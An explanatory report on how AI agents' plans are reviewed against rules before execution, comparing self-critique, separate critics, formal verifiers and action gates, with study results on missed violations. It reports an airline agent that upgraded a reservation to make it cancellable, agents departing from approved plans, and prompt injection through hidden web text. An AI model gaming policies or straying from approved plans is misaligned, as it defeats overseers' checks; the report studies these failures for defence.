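# Reviewing an AI agent's plan against stated rules before it runs

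## What is reviewed, by whom, and what can go wrong

In plan review, an AI agent writes out the steps it intends to take, a reviewer compares them with rules stated in advance, and the agent starts work only if the reviewer approves. The reviewer may be the language model that wrote the plan, a second model or a person. A reviewer's most serious mistake is to approve a plan that breaks a rule.

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected by software to tools such as a web browser, a memory or an email account. Developers call this software scaffolding. A user gives the agent a goal in everyday language, and the agent uses the tools to pursue it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists web search, software development and online purchases among the tasks that one popular agent automates. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer,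 but an agent that makes a mistake may already have spent the user's money.

### Acting step by step and planning first

Many agents choose one action at a time. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced what has become one of the most common designs. The model writes a line of reasoning, takes an action such as a search, reads the result, and uses it to write the next line of reasoning. The agent adapts quickly because every result can change its next action, but a reviewer never has a full list of its steps to read. The model may sketch a plan in its reasoning, but it can drop that plan after the next search.

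In a plan-then-execute design, a model called the planner lists all the intended steps before any of them runs, and an executor then carries them out. The executor can be a smaller and cheaper model, a few lines of ordinary code, or a step-by-step agent that handles a single item on the list. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) places an optional verifier between the two, which checks before the executor begins that the steps make sense and respect the constraints. A constraint is a rule, stated in advance, that the plan must not break, such as a budget, a ban, or an approval that the agent has to obtain.

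*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), states the reviewer's question formally. A plan is a finite sequence π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) of actions that the agent's tools allow, and a constraint is a property φ. The reviewer has to decide whether π ⊨ φ, meaning that the sequence as a whole satisfies the property.

Real plans are often less precise than this notation. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which each step of a plan has a title, some details in plain language and the name of the agent that will carry it out. A step such as "book a hotel" leaves the agent to pick the hotel, room and rate, so a reviewer who approves the step has not approved every click that follows from it.

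Designers have other reasons to want the plan first. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a study of agents for everyday jobs such as flight booking and credit card payments, argues that a plan gives users an overall picture of the task and makes it easier for them to step in during execution. Del Rosario and colleagues stress security. A web page can contain hidden text that instructs the agent to do something its user never asked for, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent settles its plan before it reads any outside page, the hidden text cannot add a step. It can still corrupt material passed between steps, such as the body of an email the agent already planned to send.

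A fixed plan makes an agent less able to adapt. The OECD explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* lists adaptation to changing inputs among the characteristics of an AI agent. If the flights sell out halfway through the job, the agent needs a new plan, and approval of the old plan does not cover the new one. Magentic-UI handles this by returning to its planning stage, where the user has to approve again.

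### A trip with three rules

Suppose that a company asks an agent to arrange a trip for one of its teams, under three constraints. The agent may spend at most $4,000. It must send no staff data outside the company. It must make no non-refundable booking without asking first. The planner returns this plan:

1. Buy the team's flights, $2,600 (refundable fare).
2. Book the hotel, $1,150.
3. Rent a van, $380 (free cancellation).
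4. Email the team's passport numbers to a travel agency.

The purchases total $4,130, which is $130 over the budget. No single purchase exceeds the limit, so a reviewer who checks each step without adding up the amounts will miss the overspend. Step 4 breaks the data rule by itself. A reviewer can see this from that step alone if they know that a passport number is staff data and that a travel agency is outside the company.

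The hotel booking in step 2 is harder to judge because the plan alone doesn't show whether it breaks the third rule. The cancellation terms are missing. A careful reviewer asks for them, or tells the planner to add a step to look them up and ask before paying if the booking is non-refundable. With that step, the plan follows the rule whatever the terms are.

All three rules are hard constraints, a term that *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) uses for requirements of correctness. The paper also describes soft constraints, which cover style and preference. A preference for morning flights would be a soft constraint, so ignoring it would make a plan worse but not incorrect.

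### Planner, critic or person

In self-critique, the model that wrote the plan also reviews it, usually in response to a second prompt containing the plan and instructions for checking it. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) includes such a prompt for planning problems whose actions have formal definitions. For each action in turn, the model must look up the conditions the action requires, verify that they hold, and write down the resulting state. It may not skip a step, and it must end with a verdict in one of three set phrases: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal has not been reached. Set wording matters because another program has to read the verdict and either start the executor or hold it back. If the same routine were applied to the trip budget, the running total would go from $2,600 to $3,750 to $4,130, and the breach would appear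 at the van.

A critic is a model that judges the plan, either a different model from the planner or the same model called separately. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the critic a different prompt, persona or model to lower the risk that it repeats the planner's mistakes. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, extend this division of labour to whole teams, in which the planner, verifier and executor can each be a different model. The critic's role overlaps with self-critique. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 write plans and then verify them under a separate prompt. They called this self-critique, although the verifying call also did the job of a critic. When interpreting such results, it helps to know whether the same model did both jobs and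 whether it judged the plan in the same conversation.

Some reviewers are programs rather than language models. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a set of checkers for the planner's output, each responsible for one aspect of the plan. Some of these can be sound verifiers, programs that never approve a plan that breaks the formal rules they were given. For the trip budget, such a program would add three prices and compare the sum with 4,000. Its guarantee holds only for the rules and inputs it is given, so if the planner writes down the wrong price for the flights, the program could approve a trip that is over budget. The paper calls all its checkers critics, including the programs, but in this report a critic is always a model.

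The remaining reviewer is a person. Magentic-UI shows the plan in an editor, where the user can change steps, ask for a new version or accept it. Commercial coding agents have a similar "plan mode", described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and xAI's *Plan Mode*, in which the agent explores a codebase but edits nothing until the user approves a plan.

In a revision loop, a rejected plan goes back to the planner with feedback, and the reviewer then judges the planner's new version. Feedback can be a bare "no", a list of errors, or a suggested improvement. For the trip, the reviewer could usefully reply that the total is $130 too high, that step 4 sends staff data to an outside firm, and that the hotel's terms are missing. The planner might then choose a refundable hotel at $980, which brings the total to $3,960, drop the email, and have each traveller enter a passport number on the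 airline's own site.

Designers cap the number of rounds because the planner and reviewer might otherwise never agree. The travel-planning system in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) stops once all critics accept the plan or after ten rounds, and Valmeekam and colleagues set their limit at fifteen. If the loop reaches its limit without an approved plan, the safe course is to stop or call a person, because the reviewer has just rejected the latest draft.

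### Whole plans and single actions

Plan review is a check of the whole plan before its first step runs. An action gate checks each proposed action just before it runs, when earlier actions have already taken effect. In the trip example, a gate that compares each price with the budget would let all three purchases through. A gate that keeps a running total would block the van purchase, but by then the agent would have spent $3,750 on flights and a hotel, and someone would have to cancel a booking or find the team another way to travel. However, a gate can check the hotel's terms on the actual booking page and catch actions that no plan listed. Dantas and colleagues state that a check before execution needs the complete plan, while a runtime check cannot cover actions that the agent has not yet generated. Magentic-UI combines the two approaches. The user accepts a plan first, and during execution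 an "action guard" stops actions that are hard to undo, such as a file upload, and asks the user again. Measurements of how well a gate catches bad actions don't show how well anyone reviews plans, or vice versa.

### Missed violations and false alarms

Any reviewer's yes-or-no verdict can be wrong in two ways. The table shows both for the trip, with the original plan in the upper row and the corrected plan in the lower row.

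| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Plan breaks a constraint ($4,130 in total, passport numbers go to an agency) | Missed violation: the agent overspends and staff data leaves the company | Correct rejection: the plan goes back to the planner |
| Plan breaks no constraint ($3,960 in total, refundable hotel, no staff data sent) | Correct approval: the agent books the trip | False alarm: the planner reworks a plan that needed no change |

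If the reviewer misses a violation, the harm can go ahead. A false alarm wastes time and computing, and too many give users a reason to switch the reviewer off. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. For example, a reviewer that rejects every plan never misses a violation, but it is unusable.

The miss rate is the share of violating plans that the reviewer approves. It can differ greatly from overall accuracy because it counts only violating plans. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 plans, of which 20 break a constraint. If it approves 5 of those 20 and judges the other 95 plans correctly, its accuracy is 95 percent, but its miss rate is 5/20, or 25 percent.

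When a plan has several faults, a single verdict doesn't show whether the reviewer found them all. Suppose a critic rejects the original trip plan because of the budget but overlooks the passport numbers. The rejection is correct and counts as a success in the table. The planner then finds a cheaper hotel, leaves step 4 unchanged, and sends the plan back. If the critic approves this version, the violation gets through. To find such cases, a study has to record which constraints the reviewer named as well as its verdict.

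The research literature uses "false positive" for both errors. In Valmeekam and colleagues' work on planning, "positive" means valid, so a false positive is an invalid plan that the verifier judges valid. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an action gate for a coding agent, where "positive" means dangerous. A false positive there is a harmless action that the gate blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous action that it lets through. A low false positive rate therefore means few bad plans approved in the planning work, but few needless interruptions for the action gate. From here on, this report uses "missed violation" and "false alarm" instead, for both whole plans and single actions.

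## Which constraints can be checked from a plan, and by what kind of check

Whether a reviewer can catch a violation in a plan depends on the rule as well as the reviewer. In the trip example, checking the budget takes only arithmetic. Checking the ban on sending out staff data requires someone to decide what counts as staff data. The booking rule cannot be checked from the plan alone, because it depends on cancellation terms that the plan leaves out.

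### Three kinds of constraint

A computable constraint is one that a program can evaluate from the plan itself. Spending limits such as the trip budget, required orders of steps, and bans on particular tools are computable as long as the plan states its prices, steps and tools in a form the program can read.

An interpretive constraint, such as the rule about staff data, depends on what words mean or what a person intended. A program could search the plan for "passport numbers", but it would miss a step that emails "the travellers' details", which may include them. Consent also needs interpretation. If a manager replies "probably fine, let me check", someone has to judge whether that is a yes.

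A run-time constraint depends on facts that emerge only during execution. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of an in-car agent that must close any window more than 20 percent open if it switches on the air conditioning. A plan written in advance can't list those windows. The trip's rule on non-refundable bookings is mainly a run-time constraint, because the hotel's terms appear on the booking page.

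Dantas and colleagues distinguish computable from run-time constraints by pairing each action aᵢ in a plan with a state sᵢ, the situation just before that action runs. A computable constraint depends only on the actions, while a run-time constraint also depends on the states, which a reviewer can only predict before execution.

Most real rules have parts of more than one kind, as the trip shows.

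| Rule | A program can compute from the plan | Someone has to interpret | Only execution reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $4,000 | The sum of the listed prices | Whether the limit includes meals and tips | The price at checkout |
| Send no staff data outside the company | Whether any step emails an outside address | Whether a passport number is staff data | What the finished email contains |
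| Make no non-refundable booking without asking first | Whether a step that asks comes before the payment | Whether the reply amounts to consent | The hotel's cancellation terms |

It makes sense to use the check that suits each part. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a paper on detecting failures in the records of agents' work, recommends separating rules that a program can check, such as data formats, from rules that need judgement, such as tone. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that combines both kinds of check. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a file of notes and email the summary to Alice. Code can limit the agent to reading that file and sending one email to Alice's address, but it can't judge whether the summary is faithful. Sapien puts that yes-or-no question to a language model and shows it only the notes and the draft. A malicious sentence in the notes might trick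 the model into answering yes, but the code would still stop the agent from emailing anyone else.

### For and against reviewing the whole plan

A review of the whole plan can find violations that no single step contains, such as the $130 overspend. It can also find missing steps. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. When an action gate checks the write, the agent hasn't broken the rule yet, and the gate can't make it read the file later. A reviewer with the whole plan can see when no later step reads the file.

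Some violations consist of steps that look harmless one at a time. In one experiment by He and colleagues, an airline agent with no guardrail was handling a reservation that didn't qualify for cancellation. It upgraded the reservation to business class, which made it eligible, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the agent full credit because the cancellation was the expected outcome. A reviewer who saw both steps together might have spotted the workaround.

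Early review also avoids the half-finished jobs that an action gate can leave. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a gate blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and Dantas and colleagues call for replication.

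A simulator can check some run-time constraints during plan review. In *Guardian Angels in the Wild*, a language model plans daily tasks that involve devices such as self-driving cars and insulin pumps. It must write the complete plan in a structured format, and a simulator tests the plan for safety and feasibility before any device acts. If the plan is unsafe, the system sends it back for a limited number of repairs or escalates to a fail-safe. In a set of 200 scenarios, the models did well on the easy and medium ones but much worse on hard ones with several devices. A test on a simulated insulin pump predicts the effect on a real patient only as far as the simulation is accurate.

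The main argument against relying on plan review is that a good plan can still lead to a violation. A step such as "book a hotel" leaves choices open, and facts can change after the plan is approved. The corrected trip costs $3,960, so if the fare rises by $100 before purchase, the trip will exceed the budget even though the reviewer made no mistake. A check just before each action can use current facts. *SAGE* (2026) describes such a check for robots, which compares each step with a symbolic record of the robot's surroundings. Across four models and 38 tasks, the check blocked 206 actions whose preconditions were not met, such as placing an object in a closed container.

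The agent may also depart from its plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and gave each plan to an ordinary step-by-step agent. They counted a run as faithful if the agent carried out, in the declared order, every step that their rules could match to an action. The share of faithful runs ranged from 12 percent for one model on software repairs to 68 percent for another on web tasks. Runs with long plans were the least faithful. On one web benchmark, a model kept to 73 percent of its shortest plans but only 6 percent of those with more than ten steps.

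Those figures probably understate the problem for a reviewer checking constraints, because a run still counted as faithful if the agent inserted extra actions between the planned ones. An unplanned email to a travel agency would not have affected the score. However, the models were fairly small, and software can enforce a plan's structure. When Oota and colleagues replaced the general-purpose agent with executors built for each type of plan, success on a set of simulated household tasks rose from 48 to 92 percent.

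Coding agents show a similar pattern with plans that people wrote for them. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which agents repaired software. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. DeepSeek-V3 rarely went outside these phases but often skipped or reordered some. Devstral-small followed the order but added its own phases. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced these departures.

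Another option is to check the results while the plan is running. In *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026), a language model derives constraints from the task at the start, and the system tests each step's output against the relevant ones. If a step fails, the system retries it. After a set number of failures, however, it accepts a plain answer from the language model so that it can finish the plan. This weakens the check on the steps that fail repeatedly.

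### Constraints that come to light late

A reviewer can check a plan only against constraints that someone has stated. People often mention a preference only when a proposal conflicts with it, and a missing tool may be discovered the same way. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation in 307 household tasks, such as removing wrinkles from a suit. Each task has hidden world constraints, such as "there is no iron at home", and hidden user constraints, such as a worry about tools that produce high heat. At medium difficulty, a task averages about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints.

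The model proposes a plan, and other language models judge it. If the plan breaks hidden constraints, a simulated user reveals them and the model tries again. To succeed, the model must reach a plan that breaks no constraints and scores at least four out of five for feasibility, plausibility, effectiveness and safety. GPT-5, a 2025 model and the best of the ten tested, succeeded on 67.75 percent of tasks and reached a plan without violations on 89.58 percent. In roughly a fifth of the tasks, its plan satisfied every constraint but missed the required score.

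The models also broke constraints they had already been given. The ten models averaged 0.5 repeat violations of user constraints and 0.3 of world constraints per task. A reviewer who tells the planner about a new constraint therefore has to check the next draft against the whole list, since the planner may fix the new problem and bring back an old one. *AdaPlanBench* evaluates only the written plan, so it doesn't measure whether an agent would follow a compliant plan.

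### A policy split between code and a judge

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which divides a company's written policy between a program and a language model. JevAct is an action gate, so its results apply to single actions, but the same division could work for plans.

The preparation happens before the agent meets any customers. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the policy and the descriptions of the agent's tools. For every tool that changes records, it writes three things:

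- A Python function works out facts from the records, such as how many hours ago the customer booked, and reports any violations that they prove.
- A list of yes-or-no questions covers what the records can't settle, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed the cancellation.
- A logical rule combines the answers. The airline permits a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds, for example, and separate questions can't express that "or".

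JevAct then tests the checks on recorded calls. Claude reviews a sample of the violations that the code reported and fixes the bugs it finds. On airline tasks held out from this process, the fixes cut the code's false alarms from 11.3 to 1.4 percent of correct calls. JevAct also drops any question that flags more than 10 percent of a tool's recorded calls, on the assumption that real violations are rarer than that. It dropped 17 of the 86 airline questions. A dropped question counts as satisfied, so the judge no longer enforces that part of the policy.

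When the agent is working, the gate goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a message. If the message contains a call that changes records, JevAct holds it back.
2. The Python function checks the call against the records.
3. A separate model, Kev-27B, answers the questions by giving a probability for each answer. The gate counts an answer as "no" only if Kev puts the probability of "yes" at 0.05 or less.
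4. If the code finds a violation or the answers fail the logical rule, JevAct discards the call and tells the agent what was wrong.
5. The agent can revise a call twice. The gate checks the first revision, but whatever the agent proposes after a second flag goes through unchecked.

The threshold in step 3 favours the agent. If Kev puts the probability that the customer confirmed at 0.20, a missing confirmation is four times as likely as a real one by its estimate, but the gate still counts the answer as "yes". In a test on 260 labelled airline calls, the judge caught 32 of the 101 incorrect calls and raised 2 false alarms on the 159 correct ones. The threshold contributed to the misses, but so did the coverage of the compiled questions. Of the incorrect calls, 42 broke none of them, because the questions encode the airline's policy and not the individual customer's request.

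After a second flag, JevAct tells the agent to reply to the customer instead of calling the tool again, but nothing forces it to. When the revisions in step 5 run out, JevAct doesn't stop the agent or call a person.

JevAct has a second check to catch customer-service agents that give up too early. Before the agent hands the customer to a human, or says that nothing more can be done, Kev checks whether any required troubleshooting steps are still open. If any are, the agent gets one revision, and its next proposal goes through unchecked. When writing the checklist, Claude first turned a step about enabling roaming into a condition that also counted as settled if the customer wasn't travelling. The judge could then treat the step as settled even if nobody had asked about travel. Under the revised instructions, a condition that nobody discussed does not count as ruled out.

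Each agent attempted each task three times with simulated customers, and a task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded every time. On 114 telecom tasks, all eight agents improved, by 16.9 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 39.5 to 80.7 percent. On 50 airline tasks, four agents improved and two got worse. The airline runs omitted the hand-off check because in offline tests it had flagged 26 percent of hand-offs in episodes that the agent had otherwise solved.

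These figures measure completed tasks, so they don't measure how many violations the gate missed. They also depend on the simulated customer. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 for this role, and the telecom gain disappeared when a different model simulated the customer.

A smaller experiment tested the code and the judge separately. With GPT-4.1 as the agent on the airline tasks, success was 50 percent without the gate, 57 percent with the judge's questions alone, 68 percent with the code alone and 72 percent with both. Each setting ran only once, so the gap between 68 and 72 percent means little. The larger gain from the code alone suggests that much of the benefit came from facts that a program could compute. Flagging every call once, whether or not anything was wrong, left GPT-4.1 at 50 percent. The same flags helped another agent, gpt-oss-120b, as much as the full gate did, so it may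 have benefited simply from a second try.

Nguyen's *VerAct* provides stronger evidence for leaving calculation to programs. A language model proposes actions, and a symbolic program checks them against the safety constraints. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, the system succeeded 80.1 percent of the time and broke no constraint. Having language models verify their own actions instead reduced performance by 41 percent. Nguyen attributes 62.9 percent of the trouble to confusion about time and 33.5 percent to arithmetic errors. Dates and sums are typical of computable constraints, so the result supports checking them with code. It is much weaker evidence for how to check constraints on consent or staff data, for which no simple formula exists.

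### Proving a plan before it runs

Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, combines plan review with an action gate. It resembles the sound verifiers of classical planning experiments, but its rules come from ordinary company policies. A language model drafts formal versions of those rules, and a person corrects them. One airline rule says that an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer hasn't already flown part of it:

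∀ c : Cancel. ∃ d : NoFlown. d ≺ c ∧ d.reservation = c.reservation ∧ d.result = true

Every cancellation must have an earlier check on the same reservation confirming that no flight has been flown.

The planner has to write its plan in a small programming language with explicit branches. One example plan looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking, cancels if the result is 24 or less, and otherwise refuses. Soteria translates the plan and the rules into statements for Dafny, a program that tries to prove properties of code. Dafny has to prove that each tool receives valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the rules. The example fails because no path checks for flown flights. The planner receives the error and can try again, up to eight times in the main experiments.

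Branches let Soteria deal with many run-time constraints before execution. The booking's age isn't known at that point, but Dafny can prove that the plan will look it up and cancel only on the correct branch. The trip's hotel rule could work the same way, with one branch for refundable rooms and another that asks the user first. A plan can also leave a judgement, such as choosing suitable flights, to a language model. The proof then assumes that the model's answer meets a stated condition, which Soteria tests when the answer arrives.

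A proof about the plan was not enough to make the agent safe. The table shows the number of violations on 50 airline tasks as He and colleagues added one component at a time.

| Setup | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 |
| Verified plan | 10 | 24 |
| Verified plan built from ready-made sub-plans | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with an action gate | 0 | 0 |

Violations can still occur despite the proof in two ways. If the planner runs out of attempts, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified plan, and in its usual mode the agent can depart from any plan. Departures were probably the larger problem. With sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini's planner produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts at planning, yet 12 violations remained until the gate was in place. Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only the actions in a verified plan. This prevents departures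 from the plan, but it also blocks harmless extra lookups.

The plan still helped the agent finish its work, because the agent could look up the remaining permitted steps when the gate blocked a call. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88 percent of the airline tasks without a violation under Soteria, compared with 52 percent with only the written policy.

Soteria recorded no violations across three benchmarks and four models. The count covers only the formal rules that the gate itself enforced, so breaking any other rule would not have been counted. The proof also assumes that the tools behave as their descriptions say. If the lookup tool returned the wrong booking date, a verified plan could still cancel the wrong reservation.

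### Errors in translating rules into code

All these systems depend on correctly translating a written policy into a form that a program can run. In a benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning. A translation can run without errors and still be wrong. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a language model translated written access rules into formal ones. With a grammar restricting the model's output, all 714 translations compiled, and the US standards agency's reference software accepted every statement. This showed that the software could enforce the formal rules, but their match to the original text was measured separately.

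*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) details the errors that arise when a language model turns a written policy into rules for an action gate. The model reads each clause five times and proposes rules from a fixed list of conditions. Ordinary code then discards or repairs the defective rules and keeps those with majority support. Before this step, 37 percent of the rules for an airline and 13 percent of those for a retailer had structural defects. For example, one retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone.

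A well-formed rule can also contradict the policy. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed the structural checks, but Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying it over recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in tasks that the agent had completed successfully. Replay works well for finding rules that block too much, but it doesn't reveal rules that block too little, because the agent's work goes on as before.

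The finished gate cut the share of record-changing calls that broke a rule from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the retailer. Yu and colleagues measured this with a separate set of handwritten rules, since scoring a gate by the rules it enforces would be circular. The gate takes facts only from tool results and what the customer says, so an agent can't get a call approved by asserting that the customer agreed.

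The gate allowed 21 of the 40 remaining retail violations because the compiled rules had left out two clauses. One limits where a refund can go, and the other prohibits a customer from exchanging an item for the same item.

The handwritten rules had also missed these cases. Yu and colleagues found them only by having another model review a sample of 160 calls and then comparing its disagreements with the transcripts. Adding the two clauses to the handwritten rules raised the measured violation rate under the gate from 3.3 to 6.9 percent, although neither the gate nor the agent's behaviour had changed. There may be more gaps, since the compiler produced candidate rules from only 8 of the 12 retail policy sections and 6 of the 8 airline sections.

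Other systems lose rules in less visible ways. If the in-car system can't match a rule to a valid tool call, it doesn't enforce the rule automatically and instead gives it to the agent as advice. This avoids invalid commands to the car, but the policy's owner might assume that software still enforces the rule. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based gate, warns that a missing exception can also lead to a wrong decision and recommends testing rules on scenarios written by other people.

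The most direct remedy is to compare the policy with the formal rules clause by clause. He et al. did this by hand, looking for every clause that a program could enforce and that concerned changing records, which took a few hours for each benchmark. When they later audited their results, they still found missing and wrongly encoded rules.

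## Self-critique by the planning model

In self-critique, the planning model checks its own plan against the policy's original wording, so nobody has to translate the rules into code. The check requires another call to the same model but no second system. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how well this works, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they told the model to check.

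### The argument for self-critique

The argument has three steps:

1. Checking a plan is easier than writing one.
2. The model has the rules, because they are in its prompt.
3. The model can therefore find the errors in its own plan.

The claim that checking is easier comes from computer science. If the trip planner can choose from 20 flights, 20 hotels and 20 vans, it has 8,000 combinations and may have to try many before it finds one that suits the team and costs less than $4,000. Checking one combination takes a single sum. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that a checker can be turned into a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the two jobs differ in how much searching they take. Whether a cleverer method can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this to the distinction in psychology between recalling an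 answer and recognising it.

Measurements on language models give this claim mixed support. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), a verification stage often judged more than 70 percent of solutions correctly, even where the solver got fewer than half of them right. That comparison overstates the verifier's ability, because if a solver is right 30 percent of the time, a verifier that rejects everything is right 70 percent of the time. *The Future of Facts* also cites a test on factual questions in which one model, Qwen-2, showed no advantage in checking, although it suggests that an advantage probably does exist there. A fact such as a date contains no working to check, so a model may have to recall it whether it is answering or checking.

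Having the rules is not enough for a model to catch violations in its own plan, because it also had them when it wrote the plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave four older models, including GPT-4o, a prose description of every action and its requirements. Depending on the prompting method, 46 to 64 percent of the plans still contained an action whose requirements were not met at that point in the plan.

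The conclusion also assumes that a model makes different mistakes when it reads a plan than when it writes one. If the trip planner added the van because it read the budget as covering only flights and hotels, it will probably approve the van for the same reason. Models can also show self-attribution bias, a tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own.

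### The retrieval objection

Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University rejects the assumption that checking a plan is easier for a language model than generating one. Computer scientists compare the difficulty of the two tasks by counting the operations an algorithm needs. Kambhampati and colleagues see language models as doing approximate retrieval, which means producing text that resembles their training data. If that is right, a task is easy for a model when its training data contains many similar examples, however many operations an algorithm would need. They also see no reason to expect relevant criticism from a model unless its training included corrections as well as correct answers.

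Their evidence comes largely from Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The hand moves one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In a variant called Mystery Blocksworld, researchers replace the names of actions and conditions with unrelated words, so "put down" might become "succumb". The logic stays the same, so the change makes no difference to a conventional planning program. GPT-4 solved 34.3 percent of the ordinary problems after seeing one worked example, but only 4.3 percent of the renamed ones.

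One reply is that checking may be easier even for a model that retrieves. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning as a long chain of deductions. A generator has to find an entire chain that is valid, while a verifier only has to check each deduction. A model has probably seen many more examples of a typical deduction than of any complete chain.

Results from newer models also make the retrieval account less plausible. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new planning tasks, some of which needed hundreds of steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner. When random strings replaced all the names, it solved 231. It recognised four of the eight puzzle types from their structure alone, so memory may have helped there, but on the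 other four it solved only seven fewer tasks after the renaming. A separate program judged every plan, so the study did not test whether the models could tell their good plans from their bad ones.

### GPT-4 reviews its own plans

Valmeekam and colleagues tested self-critique in 2023 on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote each plan and then reviewed it, using a prompt that contained the rules, the problem and the plan, but no instructions on how to check it. If GPT-4 rejected a plan, its criticism went into the next planning prompt, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the team ran the same loop with VAL, a sound verifier for plans in a formal language, as the reviewer. They also used VAL to score the final plans.

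| Setup | Valid final plans out of 100 | Average drafts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without review | 40 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 reviewing its own plans | 55 | 3.48 |
| VAL reviewing GPT-4's plans | 88 | 4.18 |

Self-critique raised the score by 15 points, but the extra attempts may account for some of that. GPT-4's verdicts were much less accurate than VAL's. It approved 38 of the 45 invalid final plans (84 percent), and those 38 made up 41 percent of the 92 plans it approved.

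### How the stopping rule inflates the miss rate

The figure of 38 out of 45 covers only final plans, so it is not the chance that GPT-4 misses a violation when it reads a plan. The loop stops as soon as GPT-4 approves a plan, so the count includes every invalid draft it approves but leaves out those it rejects, which usually go back for revision.

The paper gives no miss rate per draft, but its averages set limits on what that rate could be. The following calculation is not in the paper:

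- An average of 3.48 drafts on 100 problems makes about 348 drafts.
- Of these, 100 were final plans, which leaves about 248 earlier drafts.
- GPT-4 must have rejected all 248, because otherwise the loop would have stopped.
- If X of the 248 were invalid, the miss rate per draft was 38 / (45 + X).

The true rate is between 13 percent (38/293), if all of the earlier drafts were invalid, and 84 percent (38/45), if none were. The published totals are not detailed enough to narrow this range.

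A reviewer that rarely approves an invalid draft can still be likely to approve one over a whole run. Suppose GPT-4 cannot solve a problem and submits 15 invalid drafts, and the reviewer has a 13 percent chance of approving each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.87¹⁵, or about 88 percent. Anyone who puts a reviewer in a revision loop therefore needs to know its error rate per run as well as per draft.

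In a later experiment by the same group, GPT-4 judged 500 Blocksworld plans and approved 64 of the 345 invalid ones, or 19 percent (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*). These plans were not the drafts from the 2023 loop, so the result doesn't settle the earlier rate, but 19 percent is close to the lower limit.

### When the model rejects good answers

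Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems that GPT-4 solved in each setup, followed by its error rates when reviewing separate sets of answers.

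| Task | GPT-4 alone | Self-critique | Sound verifier with feedback | Sound verifier, 25 fresh attempts | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 42 | 10 | 21 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 44 | 7 | 96 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 72 | 19 | 15 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 14 | 0.5 | 97 |

The Blocksworld scores of 40 and 55 match those from 2023, but they are not an independent confirmation because the paper builds on the group's workshop results from that year.

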